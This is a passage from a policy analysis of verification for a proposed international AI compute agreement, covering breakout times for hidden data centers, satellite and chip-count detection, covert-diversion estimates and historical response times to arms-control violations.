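The earlier estimates of breakout time for an underground site with 100,000 accelerators vary widely depending on what already exists when the government decides to defect.

| Already in place | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months |
| An empty mine or cavern | 12 months |
| A dry cavern with a strong grid connection and stocks of equipment | 6 months |
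| A finished hall with power and cooling | 5 to 8 weeks |
| A finished hall with reserve accelerators installed and tested | Days |

Two analysts may agree on all of the engineering and still estimate breakout times of two years and six weeks, because they assume the state starts with different assets. An estimate is therefore of little use to a negotiator unless it includes a list of what the state already has. Estimates for Iran started from such a list, because inspectors had counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium. A comparable estimate for AI would need an inventory of data halls, spare power, cooling equipment and stored chips.

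As better algorithms made smaller sites sufficient, the inventory would have to cover more and more ordinary buildings.

### Mixed motives

A later study, *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019), argues that intelligence agencies and scholars often attributed a desire for nuclear weapons to states that had little or none. Analysts rarely considered other motives, even for activity that seemed plainly aimed at a bomb. The same mistake under a vulnerability agreement could lead a government to destroy the data centers of a rival that was only worried about blackouts.

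Data center operators have good reasons to worry about blackouts, storms and, since the Gulf strikes, drones. Generators that keep a site running through a hurricane would also keep it running after an attack on the grid.

In November 2026 the US Army offered companies land at nine bases for private power plants, with optional data centers. According to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), each plant must be able to run independently of the public grid, start supplying its host base within an hour of an outage, and continue for at least 14 days, preferably 90. The Army's first choice of data center is a hardened, physically isolated campus for Top Secret work, and its second is a large AI data center. The backup power is for the base, but a government could presumably redirect it to accelerators in an emergency.

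A Chinese analyst might well see this as preparation for a breakout, but there are ordinary explanations. The U.S. Army's earlier statement, *Army announces next phase of its strategic capital initiatives*, says that independent power would make bases less dependent on a vulnerable civilian grid. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* adds that building on a base may spare developers some local land-use restrictions at a time of widespread concern about data centers. The Army does not promise to buy any of the electricity or computing, so developers must find their own customers. "Hardened" is also probably less alarming than it sounds, because the standard the Army cites is for rooms that handle secret intelligence and deals mainly with spying and intrusion, not bombs.

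The Army's offer of land would save little time at first. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* reports that several of the bases already have power lines or gas pipelines. But the line across the land at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky is rated at 69 kilovolts, and a line of that voltage would usually carry well under 200 megawatts. Developers need only show how they would meet a data center's full demand within five years of signing the lease. By the early 2030s, however, the bases could have much of the power supply that an unprepared defector would lack.

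The United States would also be especially reluctant to admit Chinese auditors to these sites, because they are campuses for Top Secret work on Army bases. If it joined a vulnerability agreement, it would have to open the campuses to inspection, keep accelerators out of them, or accept that China would count them as breakout capacity.

Forethought suggests the opposite policy for Plan A, under which a country would have no military presence near its data centers or near the country hosting them. It worries that a defector could prepare to defend its exposed data centers while it raced for superintelligence, and to attack the rival's data centers as soon as the rival noticed. Such preparations give the defector more time by slowing the rival's response, though they don't speed up relocation.

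*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments short of destroying each other's compute. It notes that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but judging whether an AI project is dangerous depends on experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy, such as tariffs or extra controls. This might work for a single suspicious power plant, but it is less suited to preparations that build up over ten years, none of them serious enough to cause a crisis.

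Nuclear arms control offers a better model. After the first American-Soviet limits on missiles in 1972, American crews put shelters over missile silos while working on them. Soviet officials complained that the shelters hid the silos from satellites, and the Americans said the shelters protected the work from the weather. The two governments discussed the matter in a standing commission set up for such questions, and in 1977 the United States made the shelters about half as large, without either side having to prove what the other intended.

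### Plan A's reserve stocks

Plan A includes a form of preparation, the reserve accelerators that each country would keep if the deal collapsed. Each reserve would match the country's compute before the deal.

The reserves would soon be small compared with total compute. Forethought estimates that total compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so a reserve equal to all the compute of 2030 would be 0.01 percent of the total by 2040.

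Reserves could make the agreement more stable. A government that is sure of keeping some accelerators has less reason to hide others. It might also be more willing to destroy its rival's data centers after a violation, since it would still have accelerators if the rival retaliated.

China might not see it that way. Forethought projects that the United States will have 35 percent of all compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, but the reserves would keep the pre-deal split of 80 to 8. Destroying the newer data centers would therefore raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This would give China a strong reason to let an American violation go unpunished, and the American government would know it. Equal reserves would solve the problem, but the United States would be very unlikely to agree in advance to give up its lead.

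Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, accelerators stored in 2030 could by 2034 do work that would have taken 81 times as many in 2030. Under Plan A, an international body would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, but Forethought points out that a defector could start using the banned ones almost immediately. After a collapse, both sides would therefore be able to run 2034 algorithms on 2030 hardware.

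People who worked on Plan A have suggested limiting this danger by making part of the reserve chips with a safer model's weights built into the circuits. These chips could run only that model. They would be useful to the economy after a collapse but could not train a successor.

How much a reserve of ordinary accelerators shortens breakout depends mostly on how the parties store it. Servers in crates would still need a finished hall and three to five weeks of installation and testing. Racks already connected in a bunker could start within days, so a government that owned them would have completed most of its breakout without violating the treaty. I expect reserves would help the agreement if the parties kept them in crates, far from any spare power and cooling, and let inspectors watch the warehouses.

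The parties would also have to agree on how many chips each side has. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left the Chinese government unable to locate many of its own chips. If so, even if China declared its reserve honestly, the United States would still suspect that it had a second one.

### Ban, declare or assume

A ban works best for preparations with few other uses, such as finished underground halls with liquid cooling, or stores of accelerators well beyond what operators need for repairs. A ban on generators would affect hospitals, ports and every ordinary data center. Drafters could instead ban combinations, such as a large underground space and more than 20 megawatts of spare power at the same site. Most mines and backup power plants could then operate as before. A hydroelectric station inside a mountain has both the space and the power, so the treaty would have to list such stations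 individually and allow inspectors in.

A declaration requirement would cover more of the ambiguous cases. Each government would list its large caverns, spare power connections and stored modules, and explain what they are for. Failing to list a cavern would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. Levite notes that nuclear programs mature slowly enough for other governments to learn what drives them and influence the outcome. Declarations would let other governments use the years of preparation for a breakout in a similar way. But governments would be reluctant to give a rival a list of their shelters, and a declared cavern shortens breakout by as much as a secret one.

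The remaining option is to assume that every party has made all the preparations the treaty allows, and schedule inspections accordingly. Suppose a rival needs two months to confirm a violation, decide how to respond and attack. In the worst case, the violation begins just after an inspection, so inspections can't be further apart than the breakout time minus two months. Moving to an unprepared surface site takes about ten months, so inspectors could visit every eight months. If the defector already had power and cooling equipment, breakout would take four months, and inspectors would have to visit every two months.

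With a finished hall, breakout takes five to eight weeks, which is less than the two months needed to respond. Even if continuous monitoring detected the breakout immediately, the response would come too late. Unless the parties can respond much faster than in this example, they would have to ban finished halls. The ban would work only if inspectors could find undeclared halls.

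## Detecting relocated compute by its power, heat and chips

Inspectors could learn within hours that accelerators had left a declared site. Finding the hall that received them could take months, or years if the hall is small and nobody suspects its location. A large hall is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. If a hall draws less than about 20 megawatts, most of its traces look like those of an ordinary factory, so inspectors would depend more on counting chips and on informants.

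### Where the heat goes

A site that draws 100 megawatts releases nearly all of it as heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules, so a site cooled by evaporation alone would lose 41 kilograms of water a second, or about 3,500 tonnes a day. Cooling the site with river water that warms by 10°C would take 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, and cooling it with air that warms by the same amount would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air a second.

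A buried site still has to get rid of this heat, because the rock around it conducts heat too slowly to absorb much. In the one-kilometer tunnel described earlier for 200 megawatts, walls 20 degrees warmer than the rock behind them would absorb less than one megawatt, averaged over 100 days. The rest has to come out through a shaft, a pipe or a cooling tower. A site that burns gas for its own electricity releases even more heat, because small turbines turn only about 35 to 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. At 38 percent, a 100-megawatt site would release about 260 megawatts of heat.

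Thermal infrared cameras on satellites measure surface temperature, so they work best when the heat leaves through large warm equipment or spreads across the surface of a river. Evaporative cooling is harder to detect because most of the heat leaves as water vapor and the cooling tower stays fairly cool. Images are better at night because sunlight also warms surfaces, delivering up to a gigawatt per square kilometer at noon. Clouds block the view at any hour.

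The two American Landsat satellites together pass over each place every eight days, but each pixel of their thermal sensors covers about 100 meters, which is enough to detect a hot industrial area but not to identify which building is hot. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects images that sharp to show useful features of buildings, though nobody seems to have published a test on data centers. Even a perfect thermal image can't distinguish a data center from a glassworks that uses the same amount of energy.

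Hydroelectric stations are an especially difficult case. If water falls 100 meters through turbines and accelerators turn all the resulting electricity into heat in the same water, the water warms by only about 0.2°C, however large the station is. The AI Futures Project's scenario of smuggled GPUs beneath a hydroelectric station is therefore a good test for inspectors. They would learn little from the river's temperature, and much more from comparing the water passing through the turbines with the electricity leaving on the power lines.

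### Ajman and Colossus from above

The Federation of American Scientists tested what ordinary satellite photographs can show by studying two data centers whose locations were already public: Khazna's site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus. It compared free and commercial images with company announcements, permits and utility documents.

An image of Ajman from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center there. A free image from the day before the announcement, with pixels ten meters wide, shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was not close to complete until August. Khazna had promised to open the data center in the third quarter of 2025 but later moved the first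 phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

So satellite images can correct a company's account of a project that analysts already know about. The May 2024 image is less encouraging for a treaty, because nothing in it distinguishes the data center from an ordinary building site.

Colossus was already running, so the study looked at how much could be learned from the equipment outside. It identified three substations, rows of gas turbines and backup generators, and two kinds of cooling equipment. The local utility had given the planned capacity of one substation as 150 megawatts. Another was about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's later announcements were consistent with this. Epoch AI's method, which estimates power from the number and type of cooling units, was less precise. It put the site between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a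 published figure of 300.

Outside groups have also used aerial images to check compliance. In April 2025, a photograph taken from a plane showed 35 turbines at Colossus, although according to the study xAI was allowed only 15. A satellite image from October shows 12.

The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and lists many ways to miss even those. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and substations may be too in hot countries. Some Amazon designs show no clear sign of cooling equipment. The power plant may be far away, or a substation next door may serve someone else. Once a data center is finished, parked cars are often the only visible sign of activity. Images taken during construction can show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but the roof soon hides this layout. The study concludes that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible,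 because the buildings can look too generic.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for a government than for a research group. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so covering all of China once would cost at least $144 million. The United States could afford that and has its own satellites, but someone would still have to work out what each large building is for. Software that recognizes data centers automatically is still mostly an idea, according to the study.

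### Which traces survive at small sites

The resolutions below for buildings and power equipment follow the Federation of American Scientists where it gives them. The entries in the last column are judgments, except for 50 megawatts, which is the lower end of the study's range.

| Signature | Resolution or source | How often | Unreliable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | 10 meters for cleared ground, 0.5 for trucks | Every 5 days free, about daily on order | 20 megawatts |
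| New data hall | 0.5 meters to identify | About daily on order | 50 megawatts |
| Substation | 0.5 meters | About daily on order | 20 megawatts |
| Generators | 0.5 meters | About daily on order | 20 megawatts |
| Fuel deliveries | 0.5 meters | Several images a day needed | 20 megawatts |
| Cooling plant | 0.5 meters for towers, under 0.3 for small chillers | About daily on order | 20 to 50 megawatts |
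| Surface heat | 3.5 to 100 meters | Every 8 days for Landsat | 20 megawatts |
| New fiber | Trenches at 0.5 meters, or company records | Irregular | Any size if spare fiber exists |
| Staff | Informants and interviews | Irregular | 10 megawatts |
| Chip deliveries | Sales records and inventories | At each inventory | Depends on the number of chips, not the site |
| Silence at a declared site | Meters, cameras and live logs | Continuous | Works at any size |

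Digging leaves the bulkiest traces. The tunnel for a 200-megawatt site produces 100,000 cubic meters of rock, which weighs about 270,000 tonnes and fills 13,500 large truckloads, compared with about 140 for the accelerators. Rock expands by roughly half when broken, so a heap five meters high would cover three hectares. A 20-megawatt site produces only a tenth as much rock, which could easily be explained as waste from a working mine or a road tunnel under construction.

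Existing mines have no such heap, so analysts would have to notice new power lines, pipes or fans. Fuel deliveries would be conspicuous only if the site runs on diesel. By the earlier estimate, a 200-megawatt site would need 40 tanker trucks a day, and a 20-megawatt site would need four, about as many as a busy filling station might receive.

National electricity statistics are no help. China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, and 200 megawatts is about 0.02 percent of that.

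People may be the best source at sites too small to stand out from above. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Suppose 500 people know about a project, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.995^500 = 92 percent.

If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, the result falls to 39 percent. For a small cluster known to 30 people, even the higher rate gives 14 percent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that watches its engineers and their families closely.

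### Counting chips

Several researchers would rather track the chips than search for the buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the case in detail. Clusters of 5,000 H100s could train a model together, and each would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already exceeded 10 megawatts when the paper appeared in 2024, so a state could put each cluster in an existing building.

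Searching buildings would also intrude on a lot of work unrelated to AI. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to other work, and some data centers run secret government networks. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count them as they leave and track them from there. The paper still recommends watching construction too, because either method might miss something.

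In principle the count is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips at declared sites.

Even a small percentage error in the chip count could leave many chips unaccounted for. If a country has 20 million accelerators, an error of 1 percent is 200,000, twice as many as in the relocation example. Inspectors would also have to see the scrapped chips, since otherwise an operator could report working ones as broken.

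One proposal is to locate each chip by having it answer signals from several servers around the world. The delay before each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a chip that answers within one millisecond, round trip, is at most 100 kilometers away. This would reveal a move across a country but possibly not a move to a nearby site. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the chips would therefore probably need better protection against tampering first.

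Export controls have shown how poor the present records of AI chips are. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000, and that these made up 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, still finds gaps in how checks on resellers and other intermediaries are enforced. Under a vulnerability agreement, China would have agreed to help count its chips and could open its own records, but a government planning to defect would have a strong reason to leave out the smuggled ones.

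### How much a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that, for chips outside giant data centers, this estimate relies on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the group, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of world compute. The author thinks an American project could divert about the same share, though the group has studied that case less closely. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, quotes an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. This interval is for a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the deal,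 and the United States carries out the plan competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The group expects 1.5 percent of chips to remain untraced, which is just above the top of that interval, so the two estimates are probably related.

These are forecasters' judgments about a future world. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

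The same comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is half a percent of an implied world total of 300 million. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 million H100s would draw 2.1 gigawatts. With chips five times as efficient, the project would still need 420 megawatts, or 21 sites of 20 megawatts. A diversion large enough to matter could therefore escape the chip count and still have a serious problem with power and heat. The commenter worries that this much compute could run a great many human-level minds at high speed, and asks what would stop the project from using algorithms that everyone else had agreed to ban. A reply points out that the 1.5 million doesn't yet allow for the chance that somebody detects the project.

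*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at about 20 percent in the first ten years. That is uncomfortably high given the group's estimate that producing a decisive advantage with untraced chips alone would take more than a decade. The 20 percent figure presumably allows for errors in the group's estimates of the number of chips or the speed of progress.

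Other critics think the group worries too much. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter gives espionage a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a covert project, and he expects the other side would then bomb it. But he is assuming a different agreement, in which both governments have destroyed their chip factories. New cooling plants and power lines would stand out under that agreement, but less so under Plan A, where data center construction is constant.

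Arnold raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of how close a state is to superintelligence, because a better algorithm could matter more than another data center. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 despite years of attention to Chinese AI. He also warns that the United States could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

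His warning about algorithms matters less if inspectors only have to check whether a party has moved its accelerators, which they can do without knowing how good its models are. It matters more over time, because as algorithms improve, a defector will need a smaller site, eventually smaller than those in the table. The warning about false alarms applies from the start, because inspectors with an accurate count can tell that chips are missing but not whether the owner has hidden, sold or lost them.

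Ordinary phones and home computers are not yet a serious way to hide AI training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is too many for any government to use secretly. If algorithms improved 6x a year, though, training an equally capable model two years later would take only 0.14 to 0.28 percent of them.

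### Moves from known sites and sites hidden from the start

Baker and colleagues treat checking how known data centers are used and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks. At a declared site, inspectors know where to look and what normal operation is. If 100,000 accelerators shut down, the site's power use falls by about 200 megawatts, the logs stop and the cameras show empty racks. Inspectors would notice within hours with live monitoring, but could miss the whole move if they only visited every two months.

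This signal comes late. If the defector waits to move the accelerators until the new hall is nearly ready, they go offline only about four to seven weeks before they restart there. To get more warning, the rival has to recognize the new hall while it is still under construction.

Finding accelerators hidden in ordinary industrial buildings is much harder, partly because there are so many such buildings. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial sites with enough power, five of which hide accelerators, and a screening method flags 90 percent of the hidden sites but also 1 percent of the others. It would flag four or five real violations and about 100 ordinary factories, so each alarm would have only about a 4 percent chance of being right. Inspectors with a right to enter could check all the flagged sites in a few months. A rival that relied on satellites alone would have to accept the uncertainty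 or risk bombing an ordinary factory.

Declarations of caverns, hydroelectric stations and spare grid connections would give analysts a watch list of perhaps a few hundred places. Anyone building a hidden site would then have to avoid all of them, even though they are the places where a large site could be built fastest.

### Detection times by route

How soon a rival finds an undeclared site depends less on how often satellites pass over than on the chance that an analyst recognizes what they photograph. If that chance is p each month, the median detection time is

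ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) months.

If a relocated site has a 20 percent chance of being detected each month, the median time to detection is about three months. If the chance is 5 percent, the median is over 13 months, even if a satellite photographs the site every day.

The table applies this formula to undeclared sites. It uses a 30 to 50 percent monthly chance of detection for sites on a watch list, and the chance shown in parentheses for unknown locations. These are all guesses, since no rival has yet had to find a hidden AI data center. The times run from the first visible act to evidence strong enough to justify demanding an explanation. Confirming the violation would take longer.

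| Route | First visible act | On a watch list | Location unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks leave a declared site | First racks shut down | Hours with live monitoring, otherwise up to one inspection interval | Does not apply |
| Cover over a declared site | Concrete or earth arrives | 1 to 2 weeks | Does not apply |
| Converted building, 200 megawatts | Power and cooling work outside | 1 to 2 months | 3 to 7 months (10 to 20 percent) |
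| Existing mine, 200 megawatts | Work at the entrances | 1 to 2 months | 4 to 14 months (5 to 15 percent) |
| New excavation, 200 megawatts | Access road and broken rock | 1 to 2 months | 3 to 7 months (10 to 20 percent) |
| 50 sites of 20 megawatts | Power and cooling work at the sites | 1 to 2 months for each listed site | 1 to 3 months for the first site, years for most (0.5 to 2 percent each) |
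| 5,000 untraced chips in an ordinary data center | Perhaps none | 1 to 2 months, if inspectors can enter | Over 5 years, or never (1 percent) |
| Copied weights | Perhaps none | Probably never | Probably never |

A program dispersed across 50 sites may be exposed as quickly as one in a single large hall, because the rival has 50 chances to find a site. To destroy the program, however, the rival must find most of the sites. If it has a 2 percent chance of finding each site in a given month, it would need more than six years to find 40 of them. The search would probably speed up after the first discovery, because inspectors could trace that site's suppliers, staff and data links to the others.

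## How long rivals take to act after a violation

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and ten days later the US Navy was enforcing a blockade. But the United States left the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, more than seven years after its officials began to suspect that a new Russian missile violated it. A party to a vulnerability agreement could probably act within one to three weeks of strong evidence if it had decided beforehand what counts as a violation and how it would respond. Without that preparation, it would more likely need several months and might never act.

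### The stages of a response

Suppose Chinese auditors see on camera that 300 racks have left a declared data center in Texas. This is the first evidence of a violation, but the racks may only have gone for repair. To confirm a violation, the auditors check the repair records, count the racks at other declared sites and try to trace the missing ones. Lawyers then judge whether the treaty forbids the move, since it might allow transfers that the owner reports within a month. China's leaders decide how to respond, and its engineers or armed forces carry out the response.

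Legal judgment can take longer than the intelligence work, especially if nobody has set a clear threshold. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterrence by sabotage has a "salami slicing problem". A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A commenter below their article, apparently a co-author of the MAIM paper, proposes setting the threshold at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter argues that such a project would probably run for months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

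A vulnerability agreement can define a violation more simply, because it is easier to specify where accelerators may be located than which capabilities make a model dangerous. But much of the evidence would still concern permitted preparations, such as spare power lines and empty caverns, and lawyers could argue about those for a long time.

The stages can overlap. Commanders can move ships while analysts are still checking photographs, and lawyers can draft the charge before leaders decide whether to make it. If a government finishes each stage before starting the next, its response takes as long as all the stages combined.

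### Iklé's question

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought the arms control debate paid too much attention to catching violators. He argued that a government will cheat even if it expects to be caught, provided it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

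*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, divides the reaction to a violation into four parts: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might not keep them up if other plans mattered more to it.

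Restoring the old military balance is also a weak deterrent. A violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The equivalent under a vulnerability agreement would be making a defector bring its accelerators back. The defector would risk losing some weeks of computing for a chance to evade inspectors and win the race to superintelligence.

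Iklé therefore wanted punishment to go beyond restoration. The injured country would have to show beforehand that it was ready to spend more on defense and to risk a faster arms race. This is a problem for an AI agreement, whose parties would have signed it because they feared a race. A violator might reasonably guess that a rival with that fear would accept an apology instead of retaliating.

### Five violations and the reactions to them

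The dates below come mostly from official statements and declassified records. The Cuban case involved no treaty, but the Soviet government had given assurances that it would not put offensive missiles on the island.

| Case | Start of the violation | First strong intelligence | Public charge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | 8 September 1962, first missiles arrive | 14 October 1962 | 22 October 1962 | 24 October 1962, naval blockade |
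| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | July 1983 | January 1984 | None by force; the Soviet government agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | March 2007 | 24 April 2008 | 6 September 2007, Israeli air strike |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2007, by Iran's account | January 2009 at the latest | 25 September 2009 | 9 June 2010, UN sanctions; 22 June 2025, American bombing |
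| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008, first flight tests | About the end of 2011 | July 2014 | 2 August 2019, American withdrawal from the treaty |

The start dates are the least certain. Construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar may have begun a year or two before or after 1980, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had evidence of work at Fordow before 2007.

| Case | Start to strong intelligence | Intelligence to public charge | Intelligence to action |
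|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 36 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Krasnoyarsk | About 3 years | 6 months | 6 years, to the Soviet concession |
| Al Kibar | About 6 years | 13 months, after the strike | 6 months |
| Fordow | Up to 2 years | At least 8 months | At least 17 months to sanctions, over 16 years to bombing |
| 9M729 | About 3 years | About 2½ years | About 7½ years |

An earlier example about inspections gave a rival two months to confirm a violation, decide and attack. Only the Americans in 1962 acted faster. The median time from strong intelligence to action is 17 months, counting the sanctions as the action against Fordow, though a median of five such different cases is a very rough guide.

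Both air strikes hit countries without nuclear weapons. When the violator was the Soviet Union or Russia, the United States responded with a blockade, diplomacy or withdrawal from the treaty. The two most likely parties to a vulnerability agreement are both nuclear powers, so Israel's quick strike in 2007 is limited evidence of how fast either would act against the other.

### What made governments act quickly

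Clear evidence did the most to speed a response. The photographs of Cuba showed missile trailers and launch equipment that analysts could match to known Soviet types within a day. In the Syrian case, American analysts had noticed a large square building in the desert but could not tell its purpose until Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside it, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel destroyed the reactor six months after obtaining the photographs.

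Planning also saved time in 1962. On 4 September, well before anyone had proof, Kennedy publicly warned that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. At the start of October, American commanders received orders to prepare for a blockade. When Kennedy chose one on 20 October, the navy put it into effect in only four days. The Organization of American States approved the blockade on 23 October, giving it some legal cover without delaying it.

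Both governments also faced a deadline. The CIA expected some of the Cuban missiles to be ready within about two weeks. Israel wanted to hit Al Kibar before the reactor started up, because a later strike could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Under a vulnerability agreement, a rival would face a similar deadline, because accelerators are much harder to destroy in a finished tunnel than on a truck. But the rival would have to know that the deadline was near, and a defector would try to hide how much of the tunnel was finished.

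### What slowed them down

Ambiguity was the most common cause of delay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outward. A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was hundreds of kilometers inland, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and dropped the words "almost certainly" a year later. Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on earlier missile talks, complained that the debate over Soviet violations focused too much on technical and legal trivia, when Washington should have been asking what two decades of arms control had done to American military strength. The Soviet foreign minister did not admit the violation until October 1989.

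The 9M729 was harder still to judge because Russia had apparently designed its tests to look as if the treaty allowed them. According to Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence in 2018, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometers. The treaty allowed some tests of both kinds, so analysts had to show that both involved the same missile. A state preparing an AI breakout could likewise give an innocent explanation for each step.

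Protecting sources also delays a response. The United States accused Russia in 2014 but didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017, so other governments had little to check until then. American, British and French officials were quietly preparing a public case about Fordow, and went public in September 2009 after learning that Iran had discovered the leak and hurriedly written to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

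Allies need evidence too, and have their own reasons to doubt it. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade other governments that the Soviet Union was using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Asia. Later, the Clinton administration failed to convince critics that a Sudanese medicine factory it had bombed was making weapons. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. States are particularly slow to act when a violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

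A bilateral agreement would avoid some of this delay, since China would not need Germany's consent to respond to an American breakout. But the United States wanted NATO's support before leaving the INF Treaty, and an American president would probably want it again before bombing targets in China.

Fear of escalation can delay even the search for evidence. In September 1962 American officials restricted U-2 flights over Cuba, partly because new Soviet air defenses there could shoot one down. No plane crossed the area where the missiles were arriving for more than a month, and without that gap the 36 days might have been much shorter. Israel said nothing after the strike on Al Kibar so that Syria could ignore the attack without losing face. That is why the public accusation came from Washington, seven months after the strike. The same silence probably would not work after an attack on a 200-megawatt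 data center.

Leaders also hesitate when they doubt that acting will help. President Bush declined to have the United States bomb Al Kibar. His agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Such doubt has proved reasonable so far about Iran. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities have not yet succeeded.

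Wildeford and Delaney expect similar doubts about AI. Nobody knows how well sabotage would work, because the owner can rebuild a data center or train the model elsewhere. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as outrageous, so a leader might wait for more certainty than intelligence could provide. A treaty would change these norms somewhat by establishing in advance that moving accelerators into a mountain is a hostile act, but it couldn't make the resulting war less frightening.

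### The violations nobody found

These cases became famous because somebody discovered them, so they understate how long detection takes. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then built up a huge secret program. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they didn't learn the program's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

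The bias can be large. The median time to strong intelligence in the table is about three years. Suppose that for each of these five violations there was another that nobody ever found. After six years, when the slowest of the five had been discovered, half of all the violations would still be secret, so the true median would be at least six years, twice the median in the table.

The table also leaves out cases in which a government knew and did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Secret responses may be missing too, because if one country sabotaged another's illegal project and both kept silent, historians would have no date for the last column.

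However, none of these cases had inspectors permanently stationed where the violation began, as a vulnerability agreement would at the declared data centers. The historical record is therefore a better guide to violations at hidden sites than at declared ones.

### Four ways to act

A rival's options for responding differ in how much preparation they need and whether the rival can reverse them. The times below are estimates based on judgment.

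| Means | Preparation | Time to carry out | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own program | Weeks, if accelerators, code and staff are ready | Days to restart, months to gain from it | Mostly, though the new models remain |
| Remote chip shutdown | Years, to put a lock into the chips | Up to one license period | Yes, with new codes |
| Cyber sabotage | Months to years | Minutes to weeks | Partly |
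| Missile strike | Days to weeks for a known target | Hours | No |

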